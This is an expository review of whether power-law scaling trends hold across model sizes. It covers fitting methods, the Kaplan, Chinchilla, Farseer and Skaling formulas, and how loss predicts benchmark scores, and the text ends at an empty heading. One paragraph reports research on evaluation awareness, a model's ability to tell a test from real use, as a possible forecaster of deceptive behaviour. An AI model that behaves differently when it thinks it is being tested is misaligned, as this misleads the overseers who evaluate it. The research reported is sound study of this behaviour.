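# Do power-law scaling trends hold when many model sizes of one family are measured?

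## Power laws, model families and how many sizes are measured

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, that gives an AI model's loss or score from its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Most are power laws, in which the loss shrinks by a fixed factor each time the size grows by a given factor. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 expressed the trend as a power law. Researchers first fitted these curves to prediction error, and later looked for the same pattern in benchmark scores and in behaviours such as sycophancy, a model's habit of siding with its user over the truth. Much of the later evidence comes from a handful of sizes per model family. Whether the power laws hold when many sizes of one family are measured is a separate question.

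### Size, loss, compute and family

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size, usually written N, is the number of parameters. A "7B" model has about seven billion. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network adjusts its parameters to better predict each next token in a large body of text. The pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text kept out of training, so a lower loss is better. It is the average, over every token in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

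Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it as roughly six operations per parameter per training token, so training a 7B model on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 operations. Whether a trend is plotted against model size or compute matters when comparing exponents from different papers. If the training data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows as the square of size, and the same trend has half the exponent when plotted against compute.

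*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a scaled model family strictly, as a set of models that differ only in parameter count and number of training tokens. In ordinary usage, a family is the set of models a developer releases under one name, such as Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. These models share roughly the same design and training set, but the differences between them can affect the scaling trend.

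### The power law, its exponent and its floor

A power law has the form

y = A x^(−α)

where x is the size, y the loss or error, A a constant that sets the overall level, and α the exponent, which sets how steeply y falls. At an exponent of 0.2, doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.63. Small differences in the exponent make large differences in what an improvement costs:

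| Exponent | Error after doubling the size | Error after a tenfold increase | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | × 0.95 | × 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| 0.2 | × 0.87 | × 0.63 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.32 | 4 times |

The top row gives the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss against model size, which is a very shallow slope. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the result was influential because the trend held over many orders of magnitude, so small models could stand in for expensive ones.

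Loss cannot fall to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Many scaling laws therefore add a floor, a constant E that y approaches at unlimited scale:

y = E + A x^(−α)

The Chinchilla law of 2022 includes a floor term, E, but Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size does not. On logarithmic axes, a plain power law is a straight line with slope −α, since log y = log A − α log x. With a floor, the curve starts out nearly straight and then flattens, and only y − E lies on a straight line. Exponents fitted with and without a floor are therefore different quantities, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the floor distorts the exponent.

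A score with a maximum, such as accuracy, cannot rise as a power law forever, so the natural candidate for a power law is the remaining distance to that maximum. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives an example, using classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Plotted as a score with a maximum of 1, the results for seven model sizes flatten as if progress were running out, but they lie close to a straight line when plotted as error on a logarithmic axis.

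### Fitting the line, and what R² leaves open

The usual way to fit a plain power law is least squares on logarithmic axes. This method takes the logarithm of every size and error, then finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, which are the vertical gaps between the points and the line. Because the gaps are logarithmic, they reflect relative differences, so missing an error of 0.10 by 0.01 counts as much as missing 0.20 by 0.02. Wu and Wei fitted their seven sizes this way and obtained an exponent of 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02 and an R² of 0.94.

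R² is the share of the variation in the points that the fitted line accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared distances of the points from their average. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line, and an R² of 0 means that the line does no better than a flat line at the average. R² is a poor test of whether a line is the right shape, because almost any falling curve will have a high R² when the measured quantity falls a long way over the measured range.

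Statisticians warned against relying on R² to identify power laws well before language models. According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a low R² can count against a power law, but a high R² is hardly evidence for one because quite different curves also produce high values. In an example from *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a straight line fitted to data on links between blogs had an R² of 0.898, even though the data visibly curved on logarithmic axes. Both works concern how often values of each size occur rather than how a model's score relates to its size, but R² has the same weakness in both problems.

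R² is even less informative when the fitted formulas have extra free constants. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, generated thousands of data sets from a known S-shaped curve and fitted nine formulas to each. Even when a measure that penalises extra constants favoured the true formula by a factor of up to 500, the R² values differed only in the third to fifth decimal place. The residuals are more useful. If the points sit above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle, the trend is curved, even if R² is high.

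### Why the number of sizes matters

Any two points lie on some power law, so a fit to one 8B model and one 70B model has an R² of exactly 1 and doesn't test whether the trend is a power law. A third size makes a test possible, but fitting the floor as a free parameter removes most of it, because the curve then has more freedom to match the third point.

Suppose a family has errors of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11 at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. The curve 0.08 + 0.12 N^(−0.30), with N in billions, has a floor of 0.08 and passes through all three points. A plain power law with no floor misses them slightly, with an R² of 0.99. At a trillion parameters, the curve with the floor predicts an error of 0.095 and the plain one predicts 0.080, and the gap widens at larger sizes. Three points are not enough to tell which curve is right. If the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, a curve with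 a floor can fit three points exactly whenever the second drop in error is smaller than the first, although the fitted floor is sometimes negative, which is impossible for an error rate.

Dense sampling means measuring many sizes within one family, spaced closely enough to show a dip or bend between the smallest and largest. Sparse sampling means measuring one to three sizes per family and inferring the trend between and beyond them. Much of the work in the field is closer to sparse sampling. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) consider the three to five sizes of a typical open family too few for reliable predictions. Choshen and colleagues fit a law only where a family has at least three models. Among the papers Li and colleagues surveyed, those that gave a number used from 4 to several hundred data points,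 mostly under 50. These points can be runs that differ in the amount of data as well as in model size.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to nine behavioural measures, using the 4B, 9B and 27B models of the Qwen3.5 family. Most had an R² between 0.76 and 0.86, which the paper interpreted as a sign of sudden jumps. Three sizes are weak evidence for this, because a straight line has two free parameters and the conclusion then depends only on how far the middle model lies from the line between the other two. A jump, a gentle bend and noise would all look the same. The paper notes that fitting a curve with a break requires at least five sizes.

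A test for a power law can give very different results depending on how many points are measured, as a simulation study outside AI shows. *Model selection for identifying power-law scaling* (2015) analysed simulated time series by measuring their fluctuations over windows of different lengths. With 20 window lengths, every series passed as a straight line on logarithmic axes, but with 99, only 16% of the same series did. Most model families have fewer than 20 sizes. The range measured also matters. In another of the paper's simulations, 98% of the series passed as power laws only because the windows were too short to reveal a limit on the fluctuations.

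Measuring more sizes helps less if each measurement is noisy. Choshen and colleagues report that retraining a model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 4%. Doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only 5% at Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. A small dip between neighbouring sizes may therefore be due to chance, and researchers cannot check this in a released family with only one model at each size.

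### Four claims that sound alike

"It follows a power law in model size" can mean at least four things, and different observations would refute each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Improvement with size: larger members of a family do better | A larger member that does worse than a smaller one, by more than noise |
| Power law within a family | A reversal, or a bend that no floor can explain |
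| Same form, own constants: every family follows a power law, each with its own A and exponent | One family, measured at enough sizes, that does not |
| One curve for all families: a single fitted power law describes them all | Families that differ at equal size by more than noise |

For a quantity that improves with size, each claim implies the ones above it, so a genuine reversal within one family refutes all four. Evidence for one claim does not establish the ones below it. For example, steady improvement is compatible with many curves besides a power law.

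A power law cannot fit a score that reverses direction as model size increases. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that the slope of a + b x^(−c) is −bc x^(−c−1), which keeps the same sign at every positive x. A score that gets steadily worse with size can still follow a power law, with the sign of the exponent reversed. Caballero and colleagues propose joining several power-law segments, which allows the curve to turn. With enough segments, as they acknowledge, such a curve can fit any smooth trend, so a good fit alone is very weak evidence for it, and it has to be tested by predicting new points.

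Model families can have different slopes and still follow power laws of the same form, each with its own constants. Wu and Wei found that doubling the model size multiplied the error they measured by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, with three other families in between, and each family's models lay close to its own line. The five families don't provide equally strong evidence, though. The study included only two sizes of OLMo-3, and a line fits any two points exactly.

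The same result is evidence against a single curve for all families, as is other work. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted the benchmark scores of 92 open models. Adding facts about design and training data to size and token count improved the predictions by 3 to 28%, so size and data volume alone do not determine the score. Choshen and colleagues likewise found that the constants often differ dramatically between families, but they could sometimes use one family's constants for model size in another. With borrowed constants, the error for the 7B OLMo model was under 1% when predicting from 1B models. For the 175B OPT model, it was 15% from a 30B model and 37% from an 8.7B one.

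When a plot pools several model families, the overall trend can rise with model size even if scores fall with size within every family. This can happen when the families with the largest models also score best. A rising line through such a plot therefore cannot establish that scores improve with size within a family, let alone that they follow a power law.

### What forecasters want from the curve

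Large models are too expensive to train repeatedly with different settings, so developers fit a curve to results from small models and use it to predict the result at a larger size. This is called extrapolation, and it can work well when the larger model is not much larger than those in the fit. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, used models of 1.18B to 4.16B parameters to predict the loss of a 7B model to within 0.5% throughout its training. The 7B model was less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit.

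Public forecasts reach much further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites projections that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a scaling law stays accurate beyond its data, and a close fit to the measured models does not establish this. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports more encouraging results for small models, finding scaling laws even at a few million parameters after careful tuning, but it also advises care in extrapolating them.

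Safety researchers have begun to make similar forecasts about model behaviour, but with less data. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, follows a power law across 15 models from four families, and proposes using this trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) measures six sizes of one family and three of another. The evaluation-awareness signal rose and fell with size in the first family and declined steadily in the second.

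## Pretraining loss on dense grids of model size and data

The evidence for power laws is strongest for pretraining loss. Every training run produces a loss, and small models take little compute to train. Researchers who train their own models can also keep the design and data fixed and choose as many sizes as their resources allow. The densest grids cover 15 to 25 sizes, and the loss falls smoothly across them, typically within about 1% of a simple formula. Researchers still disagree about which formula is right, and the choice matters most when they predict the loss of larger models.

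### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data were plentiful, the loss followed a plain power law in size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13. When data were the limit instead, the loss followed a power law in the number of training tokens, D, with an exponent of 0.095. A single formula joins the two, with α_N and α_D as the two exponents:

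L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the trend at the largest sizes. The trend was this clean only after they excluded embedding parameters from N. These parameters make up the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. When they included these parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula, named after the Chinchilla model they trained to test it, adds separate terms for size and data to a floor:

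L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The published exponents are about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Because the formula includes a floor, these exponents are not directly comparable with those of Kaplan and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should double the training data whenever they double the model size. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute.

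The constants were less reliable than this advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues partially reconstructed the data for a replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They found the published constants inconsistent with the original paper's two other estimation methods, as Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) note in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

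The Chinchilla formula also shows why a plot of loss against size depends on how much data each model received. If every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, B/D^β is the same for all of them and acts as part of the floor. If every model instead trains on k tokens per parameter, then D = kN and both terms fall with size:

L = E + A N^(−α) + B k^(−β) N^(−β)

Because α and β are close, this sum looks almost exactly like one power law. Kricheli and colleagues prove that when the two exponents are similar, runs at a single ratio of data to size can barely separate the effects of size and data. They also trained about 1,900 small models and compared ways of choosing the runs for a fit. Choices that did not tie data to size by fixed ratios predicted unseen runs better in 97% of comparisons. A family's loss can therefore follow a clean power law in size that partly reflects the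 effect of data.

### Two dense grids

Researchers separate the effects of model size and data by training each of many model sizes on many amounts of data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictable Scale* with about 1,000 models and roughly three million GPU hours. Their main set has 21 sizes from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, each about a fifth larger than the last. They trained each size on 11 to 18 amounts of data and kept the network's proportions nearly constant. They call the resulting law Farseer, a name now also used for the grid.

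They first calculated how much the loss at each model size fell when the training data increased from D tokens to √2 × D. Taking this difference cancels the floor and anything else that depends only on size. On logarithmic axes, the differences lay close to a straight line at each size, with an average R² of 0.98, so the benefit of data followed a power law. The slopes differed between sizes, and in the fitted formula the exponent for data is about 0.42 at the smallest size and 0.21 at the largest.

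The corresponding test for size fit a straight line less closely, with an R² of 0.87. Li, Zheng and colleagues subtracted the data term and fitted two curves to the part of the loss that depended only on size. A power law with a constant added had a residual error of 0.0083. A stretched exponential, in which the logarithm of the loss is a constant plus a multiple of a power of N, had an error of 0.0011 and typically came within 0.09% of the points. The trend across these 21 sizes is therefore very smooth, but the stretched exponential describes it better than the power law does.

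Their full law gives every size its own power law in data:

L(N, D) = e^(a₃N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂N^β + b₂) · D^(−e^(a₁N^α + b₁))

It has nine constants, while the Chinchilla formula has five. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested both on six runs outside the fitted grid, including a 25.1-billion-parameter model. The average error was 0.50% for their law and 2.68% for Chinchilla's.

The second dense grid, SK-Grid, comes from Meta. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) describe it as 134 runs at 15 sizes from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, although their appendix lists 125 runs at 14 sizes. The grid covers small models much more densely than large ones, with runs at 16 amounts of data for the smallest model and only one for the largest. Videau and colleagues also analysed 404 of the Farseer runs, which they count as 25 sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters.

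They first examined the slope of the loss surface without assuming a formula. The rate at which loss falls with model size was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of about −1.3. A power law with an exponent of 0.3 would produce this slope, since differentiating N^(−0.3) gives a multiple of N^(−1.3). Differentiation also removes the constant floor E, so this evidence for a near-power law in size does not depend on estimating E.

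### Errors in the shape of a saddle

Videau and colleagues then fitted the Chinchilla formula to 302 of the Farseer runs, setting aside the largest models and the longest training runs. On randomly held-out runs within the fitted range, the formula had an R² of 0.995 and an average error of 0.77%. But the errors formed a saddle-shaped pattern across the grid, small in the middle and growing to several percent toward the corners, with opposite signs at neighbouring corners.

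The saddle arises because the formula adds the effects of size and data. In any law of the form L = f(N) + g(D) + E, each unit of extra data reduces the loss by −g′(D), which does not depend on N. The formula therefore predicts that a small model and a large one gain the same amount from the same extra data. This is true for any f and g, so changing the exponents cannot remove the saddle.

Suppose that four runs gave these losses:

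| | Little data | Much data | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.20 |
| Large model | 2.70 | 2.42 | 0.28 |

An additive law must assign both models the same gain from more data, and the least-squares fit sets that gain at 0.24. It predicts losses of 3.02 and 2.78 for the small model, and 2.68 and 2.44 for the large one. The predictions are 0.02 too high where size and data are both low or both high, and 0.02 too low where one is low and the other high. These errors form a saddle, yet R² is 0.99 because most of the variation comes from the separate effects of size and data, so an error in how they combine barely lowers it.

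On the real grid, the estimated mixed derivative was nonzero throughout and mostly negative, as in the example, so larger models gained more from extra data. Videau and colleagues therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power, k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

At k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is between 0 and 1, the mixed derivative is negative. The outer exponent k comes from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which ties it to the exponents inside the brackets and has no floor. The fitted k was 0.41 on the Farseer grid and 0.31 on SK-Grid.

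The table gives the average percentage error of each formula. "Larger models" are the biggest in each grid, with up to 6.4 billion parameters for Farseer and 4.9 billion for SK-Grid. "Largest runs" exceed the fitted grid in both model size and data.

| Formula | Farseer, within range | Farseer, larger models | Farseer, largest runs | SK-Grid, within range | SK-Grid, larger models | SK-Grid, largest runs |
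|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5 constants) | 0.77 | 1.48 | 2.46 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 5.17 |
| Skaling (6 constants) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 2.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Farseer (9 constants) | 1.73 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 0.90 | 3.98 |

Skaling cut the error on larger models by about two thirds on one grid and half on the other. However, the larger models in the Farseer test were less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit, and there were only seven of the largest runs for Farseer and three for SK-Grid.

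The advantage was also smaller on the reconstructed Chinchilla data and on a grid of models trained on code. In both cases, k was between 0.77 and 0.90. Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings explain part of the difference between datasets, because poorly chosen settings can change how size and data appear to interact.

Part of the Chinchilla formula's error comes from a poorly estimated loss floor, E, rather than from the missing interaction. Videau and colleagues refitted both formulas to the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, and estimated E afterwards. The Chinchilla formula's error on the largest Farseer runs fell from 2.46% to 0.79%, lower than Skaling's 1.55% with the same method. On the largest SK-Grid runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was still 3.67%, compared with 0.41% for Skaling.

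The Farseer law did much worse in these tests than the 0.50% error its creators reported, and the fitting procedure may explain some of the gap. Li, Zheng and colleagues fit their law in stages, beginning with the differences between neighbouring amounts of data. They had found that ordinary regression gave errors about ten times larger, even from more than 30,000 starting points. Videau and colleagues used one general optimiser for all three formulas. They also tried the staged method, which did not do significantly better except when predicting longer training, where it matched Skaling. But their tests removed runs from the grid, and the staged method needs those runs to compute differences. The comparison therefore shows that the Farseer law is hard to fit reliably, which is a serious drawback in practice. It is weaker evidence that the law has the wrong shape.

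Results on code also disagree. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted 117 runs and found an average error of 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for the Chinchilla law. Videau and colleagues used their own optimiser to fit a set of 117 code runs and found errors within the fitted range of 0.89% for Farseer and 0.28% for Chinchilla.

Formulas that fit almost equally well can imply different exponents and floors. As data grows without limit, the Skaling formula becomes a power law in model size with exponent αk. On the Farseer grid, that exponent is about 0.13 and the floor is 0.03, while the Chinchilla formula gives 0.27 and 0.45. Videau and colleagues do not take their low floor as evidence that the true floor is near zero, because no run is large enough for the loss to level off.

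The formulas also imply different best ratios of training tokens to parameters. For a budget of 2 × 10^25 operations, the best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla fit to the Farseer grid, and 20 to 40 under the Skaling fit. Li, Zheng and colleagues concluded from their own law that the best ratio rises with compute, whereas Videau and colleagues found that it falls with compute on the Farseer grid and rises on SK-Grid.

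A plain power law predicts loss much better when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. Videau and colleagues divided the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with its own ratio. In every group, they fitted loss as a power law in compute plus a floor, leaving out the eight runs that used the most compute. The average error on the omitted runs was 0.99%, compared with 0.60% for one Skaling formula fitted to all groups together and 2.34% for one Chinchilla formula. At 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the separate power laws were the most accurate of the three methods, with an error of 0.77%. For a family trained at a fixed ratio, a power law with a floor therefore forecasts loss well over moderate extrapolations, but its constants apply only to that ratio.

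### How the choice of models changes the fit

The dense grids keep the proportions of the network roughly constant, but developers can reach the same parameter count with a few wide layers or many narrow ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that this choice had little effect on loss. One model with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of a model with 48 narrower layers. A 3% difference is small compared with the range of losses they measured, but it is more than half the 5% reduction in loss from doubling the model size. Changes in shape between the sizes in a family can therefore noticeably distort the curve.

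McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, varied shape deliberately. They trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with 3 to 80 layers, and saved more than 4,000 checkpoints, or copies of the models at different points in training. Deeper models generally reached a lower loss for the same compute. McLeish and colleagues then fitted laws to different selections of checkpoints and compared how fast the best model size grows with compute:

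best N = constant × C^s

They obtained an s of 0.46 from the lowest losses reached at each level of compute. When they kept only checkpoints after 120 billion tokens, s rose to 0.80. The first value implies that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 2.9 times larger, and the second implies 6.3 times. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula instead, excluding the earlier checkpoints raised s only from 0.70 to 0.75.

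Fitting the formula to fewer models also changed the value of s. McLeish and colleagues chose five of their models that resembled five in the Chinchilla data, and refitted the formula to each set of five. The value of s rose from 0.51 to 0.61 for the Chinchilla data and fell from 0.70 to 0.63 for their own. Choshen and colleagues recommend five models as enough for a scaling law. Five may be enough to predict the loss of a somewhat larger model, but they do not determine the exponents well.

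Accuracy also depends on how far the prediction extrapolates. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the whole of the original Chinchilla dataset, and it described the runs well at every level of compute. When they refitted it to only the lower-compute runs, leaving a 50-fold gap in compute between the largest run in the fit and the largest one to predict, the predictions became noticeably worse. With new models of up to 2 billion parameters, the formula remained competitive for gaps of up to about 20-fold but deteriorated quickly at 100-fold and beyond.

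Their alternative treats training as a noisy descent on a bowl-shaped surface with infinitely many directions, ordered by importance. A model with N parameters can improve only along the first N directions. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this noisy quadratic system takes account of batch size, the amount of data a model processes between updates. With a gap of about 1,000-fold, Li and Maddison found the following errors, in units of 10^(−5) on the measure used for fitting:

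| Formula | Runs used in the fit | Larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Noisy quadratic system | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The Chinchilla formula fitted the small runs more closely than the noisy quadratic system did, but predicted the large ones much less accurately. The comparison is slightly uneven because Li and Maddison also fitted the noisy quadratic system to extra runs with different batch sizes. They left these runs out of the Chinchilla fit because including them made it worse.

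### Why the loss might fall so smoothly

In the noisy quadratic system, the loss due to limited size is the sum of P/n^p over the directions the model cannot adjust, from n = N + 1 upward. This sum is very close to a power law in N with exponent p − 1. A similar sum appears in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023), who propose that a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with the most frequently useful. Each skill produces an abrupt gain, but successive gains get smaller, and their total can follow a power law.

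For example, suppose that lacking the k-th most useful skill adds 1/k² to the loss. The part of the loss that remains above the floor is then:

| Skills learned | Remaining loss | Share removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.00100 | 0.1% |

Each tenfold increase in skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, the same law holds for model size. The loss still falls in steps, but after a thousand skills they are far too small to see. If the gain from the kth skill shrank as 1/k^1.34, the exponent would be 0.34, the value published for Chinchilla.

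Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made of many separate subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, while the average loss followed a power law. In language models, they found that the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a certain model size, while the loss on others declined gradually. The explanation depends on how quickly the gains from each new skill shrink. If each skill reduced the loss by half as much as the one before, the remaining loss would halve with every skill, an exponential decline rather than a power law.

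*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on geometry. A language model represents each feature of text as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model's width. It represents far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions overlap and the features interfere. For random directions in a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. In a small artificial model with strong superposition, the researchers found that loss fell roughly as 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequency. They found a similar relationship in open language models.

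*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how a trend in width could produce a trend in parameter count, N. It assumes that one part of the loss falls as a power of width and another as a power of depth, the number of layers. N grows as depth times width squared. If the first part is inversely proportional to width and the second to depth, the best design increases both width and depth as N^(1/3), and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−1/3). This exponent of 0.33 is close to Chinchilla's 0.34, although the paper notes that its measurements do not isolate the part of the loss due to depth.

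The exponent should change with the training text if it comes from how often skills are useful, but stay near one third for a wide range of texts if it comes from the geometry of overlapping features. The Chinchilla formula gives a model-size exponent of 0.27 on the Farseer grid, 0.34 on SK-Grid and 0.49 in *Scaling Laws for Code*. This variation seems to favour the first explanation, but the exponent also depends on the formula, and the Farseer value falls to 0.13 under the Skaling formula. Differences between fitted exponents therefore cannot show which explanation is right. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

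## From loss to benchmark scores

People usually compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. These are also called downstream tasks because models are tested on them after pretraining. Even if loss follows a smooth curve, benchmark scores may not. Loss depends on the probability the model assigns to every token in a text, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model rates highest. A model can therefore get better at predicting text and still choose the same answer to most questions.

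Researchers predict benchmark scores from compute in two ways. The indirect method converts compute into loss with one formula, then loss into accuracy with another. The direct method converts compute into accuracy with a single formula. Results from the two methods seem to conflict. One reanalysis found that only 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably as loss fell, but researchers at Apple predicted accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks directly from compute, with an average error of two percentage points.

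### The route through loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models at six sizes, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. For the four smallest sizes, they varied the amount of data from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. At any fixed ratio, their formula for loss is a power law in compute plus a floor. A second formula links the loss, L, to the average error rate on a set of tasks:

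Err = ε − k e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. Perplexity is e^L, so the formula makes ε − Err a power law in perplexity. As loss falls, each further reduction of the same size lowers error by more.

Gadre and colleagues fitted both formulas to small runs and chained them to predict a 6.9B model's average error rate over 17 tasks, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train that model. The table gives the gap between predicted and measured error rates, as a percentage of the measured rate. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

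| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

The average was far more predictable than any single task, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and similar in size, the error on their average would be about a quarter as large. The improvement in the table is much bigger, so an error as low as 0.05% is probably partly luck. It is also sensitive to which models are included in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4B model out of the fit for the second formula, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The loss forecasts needed less compute. Small runs predicted the loss of a model trained with 300 times as much compute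 to within 0.7%.

### How often a single task follows the curve

Gadre and colleagues had chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46. They plotted each task's score against loss and sorted the plots into six classes by shape:

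| Class | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a nearly straight line, once the loss has been transformed (for example, into perplexity) |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Non-monotonic | It rises over part of the range and falls over another |
| Noisy | It improves, but with wide scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It barely changes and then rises abruptly, so an S-shaped curve fits better |

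Of the 46 tasks, 18 (39%) were predictable, and the other 28 fell into five other classes. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for how straight a line has to be, so other researchers might sort borderline tasks differently. In two of the five classes, noisy and breakthrough, scores still rise with scale. A straight line doesn't describe those scores well, but a different formula might.

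Many of the irregular plots may come from models that were too small for the task. By Gadre and colleagues' test, 29 of the 46 tasks gave little or no signal for their 154-million-parameter models. The other 17 passed the test and made up the predictable average, but Lourie and colleagues still found a non-monotonic trend for one of them, a set of everyday reasoning questions called CommonsenseQA.

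The trend also depended on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to score much higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training set looked better. A curve relating loss to accuracy for models trained on one kind of data therefore cannot safely be applied to a family trained on another.

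To see whether a task keeps its shape under different conditions, Lourie and colleagues turned to a second collection, DataDecide, which Magnusson and colleagues had released. They used 200 checkpoints from it: five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training sets, and eight points during training. The two collections had ten tasks in common, and three of them changed noticeably:

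| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Non-monotonic | Clean, predictable improvement |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Visible upward trend | No trend |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Upward trend | Upward trend with a different shape and amount of noise |

On BoolQ, the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show, so the label "trendless" can reflect the sample of models as much as the task. The CommonsenseQA result is more worrying for anyone who attributes a reversal to scale. The two evaluations used different numbers of answer choices, prompts and worked examples, and the models differed in design. Any of these differences could have produced the dip. Errors in a test can also distort a trend. The software behind the first set of scores had an incorrect answer key for SocialIQA, another shared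 task, which Lourie and colleagues left out of their analysis.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

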